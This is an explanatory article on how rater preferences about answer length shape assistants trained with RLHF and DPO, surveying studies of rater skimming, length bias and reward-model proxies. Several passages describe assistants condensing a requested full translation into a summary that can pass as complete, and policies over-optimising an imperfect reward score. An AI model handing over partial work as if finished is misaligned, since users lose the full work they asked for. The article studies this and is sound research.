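# Rater preferences for short or summarised answers, and their effect on trained assistants

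## How raters' choices train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training, on a huge body of text, such a model can continue a passage but is poor at answering a question. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives an example. When given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, calendar facts and the deadline for an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

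Part of that further training relies on people who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Whatever these raters like about an answer, including its length, can become a habit of the assistant. If they prefer brief answers, the assistant might condense a text that the user asked for in full, whereas a preference for long answers would probably make it go on too long.

Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, choose between two answers to the same prompt. The two answers, with a label marking the rater's choice, form a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use a large number of these pairs to change an assistant's behaviour.

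### From comparisons to a score

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with the help of about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. A model that imitates short answers will tend to write short answers even before raters have compared any answers, so an assistant's short answers are not by themselves evidence that raters prefer them.

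Next, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The choices were noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

Those pairs then trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score r. To build it, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, the one that predicts words, with one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

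P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 0.4 more than answer B, z is 0.4 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.67), so a rater should choose A about 60% of the time.

Training fits the reward model's scores to raters' choices. For each pair in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 0.4 higher than B, the loss is 0.51 when the rater chose A and 0.91 when the rater chose B. Each choice shifts the scores to make that choice more probable. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, these shifts cancel out when the gap is about 0.4, and the gap settles there.

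The formula has two consequences that matter for length. First, it uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. Second, the reward model learns the same 0.4 gap from a 60% preference for A whether every rater was nearly indifferent or six in ten strongly wanted A and four in ten strongly wanted B.

Reward models are also fairly rough predictors of raters' choices. Those that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors who supplied their training data, and about 70% for contractors whose choices were not in that data. Contractors agreed with one another at close to the same rate.

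### From a score to a habit

The last step trains the assistant itself, which researchers call the policy at this stage. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model takes the place of the raters in this step. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this training, with no human labels on any of them.

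Training an assistant to maximise a reward model's score is risky because the score is an imperfect measure of what people prefer. OpenAI called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" in its account of a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts. Its researchers trained policies to optimise the score to varying degrees and asked people to judge the summaries. Past a certain point, further optimisation made the summaries worse.

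The usual brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy earns its reward score minus a charge for drifting away from the model it started as:

average of r(answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

In practice, the penalty builds up word by word, wherever the policy gives its own wording a higher probability than the starting model would have. The number β scales the penalty, so the lower β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model for a small gain in score.

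*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy under this trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and A scores 0.4 more than B. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time. A mild majority preference has become near-uniform behaviour, though no rater expressed a strong view. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps and need not get that far, but training pushes in this direction, which bears on the finding that preference training tends to lengthen answers.

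Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Developers have expanded their training methods since InstructGPT appeared four years ago. Lambert's book describes preference training as one of three methods that they now combine, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Lambert assigns style to the preference stage, and length is largely a matter of style. In the chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes the balance between human and AI judgements in the preference data behind current models as unknown.

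### Four things "shorter" can mean

Suppose a user pastes in a German notice from a landlord and asks for a full English translation. A long-winded assistant replies in 46 words: "Sure, happy to help! Here is the translation: Dear residents, the water will be turned off on Tuesday from 9 to 11, because a plumber has to replace a valve in the cellar. Please make sure that you close all taps beforehand. I hope that helps!" There are at least four ways to shorten this reply.

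| What changes | The shorter answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | Sure! Translation: Dear residents, the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 11 while a plumber replaces a cellar valve. Please close all taps first. Hope that helps! | 30 |
| Less padding | Dear residents, the water will be turned off on Tuesday from 9 to 11, because a plumber has to replace a valve in the cellar. Please make sure that you close all taps beforehand. | 34 |
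| Less detail | Sure, happy to help! Here is the translation: Dear residents, the water will be turned off on Tuesday from 9 to 11. Please make sure that you close all taps beforehand. I hope that helps! | 35 |
| A summary in place of the translation | The notice announces a water shut-off on Tuesday morning for plumbing work and asks residents to close their taps. | 19 |

The tighter wording keeps everything, including the pleasantries, in fewer words. Cutting the padding, meaning words that add no information the reader needs, saves twelve words. Cutting the mention of the plumber saves eleven, but the user no longer knows why the water is off. The two cuts are hard to distinguish by word count alone. The summary is the shortest version, but it isn't a translation, and a user can't learn from it when to fill the kettle.

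Raters may therefore prefer shorter answers in one of these senses but not in another. OpenAI (2024) drew a similar distinction in an early version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It told assistants to avoid redundant text, but also to prefer a complete, usable piece of work to a partial one that leaves the user with more to do. Cutting pleasantries follows both instructions, but giving a summary in place of the full work breaks the second.

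Some raters work under more detailed rules. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told raters to penalise irrelevant detail under clarity and missing information under completeness. Raters were to judge length against what the prompt called for, and length in itself was usually to have no direct effect on the ranking. They were to slightly prefer the shorter answer only when two seemed tied. A summary given in place of a requested translation would presumably lose on instruction following, which is near the top of the list of criteria.

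### What a single choice leaves out

A rater who follows those rules distinguishes between kinds of shortness while reading, but gives the verdict as a single whole number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a record of which answer won.

If a rater compares the 46-word translation with the 19-word summary and picks the summary, the rater may have found "happy to help" irritating, wanted only the gist, thought the plumber irrelevant, or been tired and glad of less to read. Each reason produces the same label and changes the scores in the same way. The label also doesn't show that the summary was good. As Lambert points out in the chapter on preference data, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that the reward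 model may therefore pick up surface patterns, such as scoring longer or more polite answers higher, instead of the quality the rater had in mind.

More comparisons can help identify what raters prefer. One rater ranking all five versions of the landlord's notice would produce ten pairs. If the clean translation came first and the summary last, that would be strong evidence against a preference for fewer words as such. A large dataset can provide similar evidence across many raters if it contains enough pairs in which padding, detail and word count vary independently. If they mostly rise and fall together, the data cannot show which of them led to higher rewards, and the trained policy may optimise for the wrong one.

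Wang and colleagues collected a sentence or two of explanation for each verdict, and about 31% of the explanations contained a word related to length or detail. This shows that raters considered length, but not whether they preferred shorter or longer answers, because the list of such words includes both "concise" and "thorough".

Most datasets don't record why raters chose as they did, so researchers have to guess. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o propose reasons for about 18,000 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. GPT-4o gave thoroughness as a reason in 39% of cases and conciseness in 15%, with two reasons for most choices. Fifty people recruited to check the explanations picked the one GPT-4o had generated more than 70% of the time. They were also guessing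 at a stranger's motives, so their agreement shows little more than that the explanations are plausible.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings from 1,396 participants who had also scored their reasons for preferring an answer. Those reasons followed the qualities people perceived, such as helpfulness, more closely than anything measurable in the text. Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who sincerely reports choosing an answer because it was informative may still have been responding partly to its length.

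The survey in that study had no question about length, but participants could write comments. An automatic search found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked at least once for longer ones. The search probably caught only about a fifth of such requests, so both percentages are likely too low. Still, they suggest that raters disagree about length, and that more of them may want longer answers, which a summarising assistant would not give.

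Raters choose between answers of different lengths far more often than they write comments, and the reward model learns from these choices. Do raters tend to prefer the shorter or the longer answer, and does training make the assistant habitually write that way?

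## Which answer raters choose when lengths differ

In most ordinary preference data, raters choose the longer answer slightly more often. The longer answer usually has more content, so this doesn't necessarily mean that raters prefer length itself. When the content is roughly the same, raters tend to choose the shorter version.

### Answers that happen to differ in length

HH-RLHF is a public collection of about 169,000 preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Each pair is two copies of a conversation that differ in the assistant's last reply. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the chosen texts average about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of just under three words. The medians are 739 and 716 characters.

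These totals appear to include the shared conversation as well as the final reply. Subtracting one total from the other removes the shared part, so the gap of three words is still correct, but it is a larger fraction of the reply alone than 16 characters in 956.

An average length gap also doesn't show how often raters choose the longer reply. The same average could result if raters nearly always picked a reply that was a few words longer, or if they picked much longer and much shorter ones about equally often. In HH-RLHF, most of the gaps are close to zero, and a reply's chance of being chosen rises only weakly with its length. Still, adding reply length as an input to the researchers' best reward model raised its accuracy in predicting choices from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score raised it to 78%.

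Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, measured how often raters prefer the longer of two answers. They put 20 questions on health, finance and local culture to a range of models in each of ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each of the 21,690 resulting pairs. The majority preferred the longer answer somewhat more than half the time. This preference grew stronger as the gap in length increased, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words.

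GPT-4 judged the same pairs as the human raters and chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words. The human raters favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did, so their figure was probably a little above 60%.

Watts and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because many models write these languages poorly and their very long answers sometimes contained gibberish. If so, length and quality were correlated at shorter lengths too, because a model that is fluent in Odia or Tamil can presumably write more before it produces gibberish. The researchers also read some of the pairs and found that people tended to prefer answers with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. Examples make an answer longer, so a rater may choose a longer answer for its examples rather than its length.

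### Separating length from the model that wrote it

Chatbot Arena has a way to remove part of this entanglement. Its ordinary ranking gives each model a single Bradley–Terry strength, s, based on all the votes. The style-controlled ranking adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + β × length difference + formatting terms)

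If the length coefficient β is zero, length makes no difference after controlling for the strength of the two models and for formatting. A positive β means that the longer answer wins more often than model strength and formatting would predict. Without the length term, a model could rank higher just by writing longer answers.

LMSYS, the research group that started the site, introduced this correction in *Does style matter?* (2024) to find out why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. The ranking changed once the formula controlled for length and formatting. Arena, as the organisation behind the site is now called, put the coefficients on a common scale and describes length as the dominant style factor and the formatting effects as second order.

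The correction handles differences between models better than differences between one model's answers. If a strong model always writes long answers, its strength no longer inflates the estimated effect of length, because s accounts for that strength separately. But a model may also write more on questions it is better at answering, and then its longer answers are better for a reason the formula doesn't include. Arena later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers, and acknowledged then that its analysis was observational and that such hidden factors might remain.

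Loading time may also affect which answer raters choose. A long answer can take longer to appear, so impatience could look like a dislike of length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a similar ranking based on users' votes, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

### When the instructions mention length

Unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote as they please, the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference followed detailed rules. They compared two answers and also rated each one from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to the length the prompt called for. If the user asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings if their prompts differ.

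This measure is better than a word count for judging whether an answer is too long, but it does not separate padding from detail, because the guidelines allow a 5 for both repetition and "rich and insightful detail".

Wang and colleagues instructed raters to consider length normally only in a tie, and then to choose the shorter answer. The verbosity rating should therefore have almost no relation to the overall verdict, and a small preference for brevity in this dataset could come from the instructions rather than the raters' own taste.

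Instructions can also draw raters' attention towards greater length. Raters of code had to check that it had enough comments to be readable, and 38% of their explanations contained a word related to length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that instruction. An assistant trained on these judgements might learn to comment its code more fully, regardless of whether raters enjoy long answers.

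### Lists, prose and minimal replies

Long answers often differ from short ones in several ways, and may have more headings, more examples or a different tone. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for such features without choosing the features in advance.

The researchers first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then broke this difference down into features using a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input with only a few active features at a time. About four of the 32 features were active for a typical pair. The researchers gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and had it describe how the answers differed, for example "uses emojis". They kept a description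 only if it matched the feature's values on 300 other pairs.

The last step was a regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature difference + γ × word-count difference)

Here γ accounts for the effect of length, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with raters' choices among pairs of answers with the same gap in word count. Movva and colleagues converted β into a change in win rate, in percentage points. They excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the results concern matters of taste and judgement. They caution that the effects are correlations, so a feature may not have caused the choice.

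Formatting had some of the largest effects. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose among four answers from the same model, writing in prose instead of lists lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. If structured answers also tend to be longer, part of this preference for structure could appear as a preference for longer text in a study that measured only length.

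Some people prefer paragraphs to lists. In Community Alignment, some people had judged enough conversations for the researchers to estimate a separate β for each of them. The β for prose averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between people. In a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, about 19% of people fall above zero, close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues estimate prefer paragraphs. Their estimate comes from a fitted model, not a count of individuals. The preference also varied with age, education and gender. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together would still learn to favour lists.

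Preferences about how much an answer should explain vary more across the datasets. The table below lists some of the features Movva and colleagues found. PRISM consists of conversations about values and contested topics, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The Reddit data are comments written by people, with upvotes instead of raters' choices.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
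|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives several informative sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Replies briefly, with no explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a wordy, reflective essay, not a concise answer | +10 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31 | 19% |
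| Reddit | Gives a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives a detailed reply of several sentences with explanations | −10 | 30% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives a verbose, detailed response | +2 | 25% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives a terse response | +5 | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives structured detail with examples and tools | +3 | 14% |

The regression behind these numbers already accounts for word count. Terse answers are nearly always short, so the regression divides the effect of brevity between the terms for terseness and word count. The +5 on Chatbot Arena therefore means that terse answers won more often than their word count alone would predict, not that visitors chose them more often than long ones.

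The descriptions are also approximate. On Reddit, concise advice and long explanations both seem to do well, while another feature whose description is much like the one for long explanations does badly. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a few words can't capture everything a feature responds to. Readers of a joke thread may also want something different from readers of a thread about tax. The effects on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are only a few points, which is too small to conclude much from.

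The large penalties are more informative. They fall on replies that leave out the explanation or guidance the person presumably wanted, such as a bare "yes" to a difficult question. If raters in PRISM or PKU-SafeRLHF taught an assistant anything about short answers, it was probably to avoid the barest ones.

### The same answer at two lengths

None of these comparisons can show which answer raters would choose if the longer one added nothing useful. To test this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o answer 100 short English questions from Chatbot Arena as helpfully as it could. They then asked it to make each answer longer but "change *nothing* else".

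The researchers had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared the long version with this second rewrite instead of the original, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, such as smoothing its style. GPT-4o had rewritten both versions at least once, so any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out.

Three raters from the United States or Britain judged each pair and could declare a tie. After the researchers removed ties and pairs on which the raters were fully split, 89 pairs remained. The majority preferred the longer version in 30 of them (33.7%) and the shorter version in 59. The margin of error for a sample this size is about ten points either way, so the share favouring the longer version is clearly below half.

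The preference was weaker among individual raters than this figure suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, which implies 14 unanimous pairs and 75 split ones. Majority voting magnifies a small preference. If each rater independently chose the shorter version 61% of the time, it would win about 66% of the majority votes. So the typical rater probably had only a mild preference for the shorter text, similar in size to the preference for longer text in PARIKSHA.

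Four reward models also scored pairs made in this way. On average, they gave the longer version the higher score 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Both figures concern length alone. The paper's better-known correlations with human and reward-model choices, −0.12 and +0.36, are averages over five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

The rewriting did not hold the content completely fixed in one of the paper's sample pairs. The short version has ten words: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version has 41. It replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification through resistance training" and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. It also adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, which may be useful information.

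A rater who preferred the ten-word sentence may have been reacting to the longer version's stiff language rather than its extra 31 words. But the longer version lost in most pairs even though its added information should have helped it. The experiment is therefore better read as a test of inflated text against plain text than as a test of length alone.

This result also provides little evidence in favour of summaries. The raters chose between two answers to a simple question, and GPT-4o was instructed to keep the content the same when shortening the text. In the landlord's notice example, this is like choosing between the clean translation and the one with the pleasantries. A preference for the clean translation is no reason to think that a 19-word summary would do as well.

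### How the same raters can lean both ways

Suppose a rater adds 0.5 to an answer's score for each useful point and subtracts 0.01 for each word, because reading takes effort. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rater with fixed preferences can choose the longer answer in one comparison and the shorter answer in another.

In ordinary data, an answer that is 60 words longer might contain two more useful points. It gains 1.0 for the points and loses 0.6 for the words, which puts it 0.4 ahead and gives it a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the 60 extra words are only padding, the answer is 0.6 behind and wins about 35% of the time. The rater dislikes extra words in both cases, but the dislike is hidden in the first because the useful points outweigh it.

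The same reasoning can account for the shrinking advantage in PARIKSHA. If an answer needs 120 extra words to make the two extra points, the added length outweighs the points and its chance of winning falls to 45%. In the actual data the advantage shrank but did not reverse, and the gibberish that Watts and colleagues suspected would explain that equally well.

The useful points in this example are a confounder, a hidden factor related to both length and the rater's choice. Controlling for the strength of the model or the number of lists removes only some confounders. Rewriting the answer removes more, but it produces artificial text that real assistants might never write.

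The two kinds of study also differ in other ways. Many of the answers in HH-RLHF and PARIKSHA came from fairly weak models, whose short replies may often have been incomplete. GPT-4o's replies to one-sentence questions were probably already complete, so lengthening them would add little except padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature may become more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. For example, a rater who sees the same three benefits of exercise in 10 words and in 41 will almost certainly notice the difference in length.

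They also measured the correlation between length and the recorded choice in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection on which the four reward models had trained, and found it much the same as in their rewritten pairs. So the preference for longer answers does not necessarily look stronger when length varies naturally. However, as Wang and colleagues point out, Skywork combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models.

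The natural comparisons matter more for training than the controlled one, because reward models usually learn from them. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause the preference. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model will fit the data better by scoring longer answers higher, even if every rater would have preferred the same points in fewer words.

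### Differences between tasks, devices and raters

Raters might still strongly prefer brevity in some circumstances, most obviously when a prompt asks for a short answer. A rater who follows the HelpSteer3 guidelines should mark down an answer that ignores a requested format. On Chatbot Arena, however, answers that ignored an instruction to reply with a single word did 2 points better than their length would predict. These cases made up only 1% of pairs, so the result may well be chance, but it gives no sign that visitors penalised the extra words.

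The strongest result in favour of concise writing is the 31 points for direct advice without elaboration on Reddit. Upvotes come from people browsing a thread, who may be less willing to read a long comment than someone waiting for an answer to their own question. The feature also combines concision with directness, so a comment could be popular simply because it answers the question.

The raters in PARIKSHA leaned towards the longer answer even though they did all their work on smartphones, where a 300-word answer can take a good deal of scrolling. There was no comparison group on larger screens, so we can't tell whether the phones weakened that preference. Most of the raters whom Watts and colleagues interviewed had also never worked with a language model's answers before, which makes any effect of small screens hard to separate from that of inexperience.

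There is less evidence on how raters' expertise affects their choice. Wang and colleagues recruited raters with relevant degrees for science questions, and about 34% of these raters' explanations contained a word related to length or detail, against 31% for general prompts. The figures are close, and raters can use such words to praise either brevity or thoroughness. Movva and colleagues found that raters' preference for lists varied with education, but a list can be long or short.

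A cleaner test would give specialists and newcomers the same pairs of rewritten answers, on phones and on computers. An explanation that a newcomer needs may be tedious to a specialist.

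## How raters read long answers

A rater who chooses the longer of two answers may not have read all of it. Researchers who track mouse or eye movements find that readers pay most attention to the early part of a long answer and often skip words near the end. Padding or a missing passage there may therefore have little effect on which answer the rater chooses.

### Where raters start skipping

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how people read 1,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They published the records as the PreferRead dataset. The screen showed the prompt and both answers blurred, and raters had to move the mouse over the text to reveal it. The 300 raters, all native English speakers, judged ten pairs each, with three raters per pair.

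On average, raters skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, roughly 16% and 11% of the average answer of about 136 words. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped progressively more towards the end, especially in rejected answers. The researchers suspect that raters often recognise the worse answer early and then read less of it.

A second measure gives a much higher figure for unread text. The pointer rested for at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words in the answers, so it missed about 60 words of a typical answer. The lower counts presumably use a stricter definition of skipping. Readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the", so 55% doesn't mean that raters ignored nearly half the content. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, a laboratory eye-tracking study, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found that people's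 eyes never settled on about half the words, even though the answers averaged only 58 words.

Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38%, but to the prompt in only 26%. A rater who doesn't return to the prompt has to remember that the user asked for the whole text.

The raters in PreferRead often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. If raters chose the left and right answers about equally often, two of them made the same choice about five times in eight. Raters who agreed had covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57%), and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the judgements. But two raters who both skip the last paragraph can easily miss the same error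 and still agree.

After each choice, raters picked a reason from a list that included "More Concise". The researchers don't report how often raters picked that reason, which would be direct evidence about brevity bias. They released their data, so others could calculate it.

The blurred screen may have exaggerated the skipping, because it makes each word harder to read. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 people commented on the mouse tracking, and seven complained that it slowed them down. But the study left out the longest tenth of the items, and no answer had more than 338 words. Raters might skip a much larger share of an answer that is several pages long.

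### Reading without the blur

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) let people read normally while software recorded their mouse movements and estimated from a webcam where they were looking. The 59 crowd workers asked their own questions about topics from Wikipedia and read answers from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.

People focused mostly on the early part of medium and long answers. They reached the end of short answers quickly and spent much of their attention there. Some people barely read the answers, even though the researchers had already excluded 24 workers after checking how much text they had viewed and how well they summarised the conversation.

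The further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. A model that used reading behaviour predicted their choices correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. People may read on because they like an answer, or they may come to like it because they have read more of it. Length could also explain part of the link, since a reader can get further into a long answer than a short one.

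Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found instead that people spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers. Their 24 participants read and rated one answer at a time. The answers were too short for participants to skip much at the end, and a reader may spend longer on a word because the sentence is confusing.

### How much time a pair gets

Raters' pay gives a rough idea of how quickly they work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for overall quality. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under about 83 seconds. In that time the rater had to read two answers and the prompt, which sometimes contained a whole news article.

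Raters paid by the pair also earn more per hour if they work faster. Raters in PreferRead received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and the pairs alone contained 3,000 to 3,500 words. Chang and colleagues set a minimum time instead of a maximum, but it was only 90 seconds for at least three questions, including the time to type them.

Professional raters may be more careful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the company's raters were similar to the freelancers on sites such as Upwork, and that some were much more careful than its own researchers. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Little public evidence exists about the pay and time limits of the raters used to train current assistants.

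### Faults that take effort to find

Hosking and colleagues also tested which faults raters overlook. They had five language models answer prompts in different styles, including hesitant and authoritative ones. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a fault, excluding refusals.

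| Style | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the prompt: raters | Misrepresents the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the raters found the fewest there. The raters were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but a confident tone seems to have made them less likely to notice errors. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because the 300 answers were spread over five styles, and the researchers acknowledge that their own labels may be biased. The models are also from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

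The errors in representing the prompt most resemble those an assistant makes when it condenses a text. To find one, a rater has to compare the answer with the material in the prompt. A rater has to make the same kind of comparison to notice that a translation has lost a paragraph, so hurried raters would probably miss many omissions too.

Such faults also had little influence on overall quality scores, which came from a separate group of raters. Refusals, which are obvious at a glance, lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less.

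### Reward models trained on half an answer

The second half of an answer seems to add little to what a reward model learns. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on the shortened pairs, keeping the original labels. They measured how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

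| Training data | Whole answers | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 67.1% |

Language models wrote the answers in the first three datasets. SHP consists of Reddit comments and people's votes on them, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to text written by models.

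DPO gave a similar result. With GPT-4o as judge and a correction for length, a Llama model trained on half-length Skywork answers beat a baseline model 25.2% of the time. The same model won 24.9% of the time when trained on whole answers, and about 21% before training.

Some losses don't show in the overall scores. When the researchers removed the second half of the Skywork answers, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 73%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 78%. The improvement with RLHFlow also came from reasoning.

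These results don't show that raters stopped reading halfway. An answer that starts well usually continues well, so a rater who read every word could have produced the same labels. Cutting every answer by the same fraction also preserves relative length. Answers of 400 and 300 words become 200 and 150, so the reward model can still learn that longer answers tend to win.

The method is also a poor test of whether endings matter when an answer is incomplete. Suppose one translation covers a whole document and another, equally good, stops halfway through. Cutting the second half of each removes the point where the shorter one stopped, so the reward model can learn only from the difference in length.

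### What an unread ending could teach

If raters seldom read endings closely, faults there should lower an answer's rating only slightly. None of these studies tested this inference, but a small calculation shows how the effect would work. It uses the invented rater from the previous section, who likes useful points but dislikes extra words.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one ends with 60 words of padding. As before, raters who read the ending rate the padded answer 0.6 lower and choose it about 35% of the time. If only 30% of raters read the ending and the rest choose at random, the padded answer wins about 46% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.6.

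If the 60 words contain two useful points, raters who read them score the full answer 0.4 higher, and it wins 60% of the time. If only three in ten raters read that far, it wins 53% of the time, and the learned gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12. When raters skip the ending, the penalties for omission and padding shrink by about the same amount, so the same reading habit could support long answers or incomplete ones.

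Real raters who skip the ending probably don't choose at random, because they can still see how long each answer is. They will favour padded answers if they take length as a sign of thoroughness, or incomplete answers if length looks like work. The slight lean towards longer answers in ordinary preference data fits the first possibility better. Readers in the webcam study paid more attention to the endings of short answers, so these may also benefit less from skipping.

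However, when Chang and colleagues used their participants' choices to train eight small models with DPO, the models' answers became about 9% shorter on average. The training also had the models imitate the chosen answers, so the change may not come from the preferences alone.

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of answers. This would presumably lead raters to penalise both padding and omissions more, but it would also make ratings slower and more expensive.

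### Judging one message at a time

A rater who reads every word of an answer may still see only part of the relevant exchange. When Patel asked why chatbots were wordier than some people wanted, Schulman said one reason might be that developers tend to train on one message at a time. Judged alone, a clarifying question or a short reply that invites a follow-up looks "less complete" than an answer that covers every possibility. Schulman gave no data for this, but it fits Lambert's description of normal practice, in which raters give a preference only for the reply to the last prompt in a conversation.

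Schulman also wondered whether faster models would remove the impatience caused by slow loading. If the whole answer arrives at once, readers can skim past the boilerplate and may prefer to have the full text.

Suppose an assistant summarises a contract and offers to translate the whole text. A user can accept by sending another message, but a rater who judges only the first reply can't, so a full translation should look better to the rater. Judging single messages would then discourage summarising, at least when the rater can tell that something is missing. A neat summary without such an offer might still pass for a complete answer.

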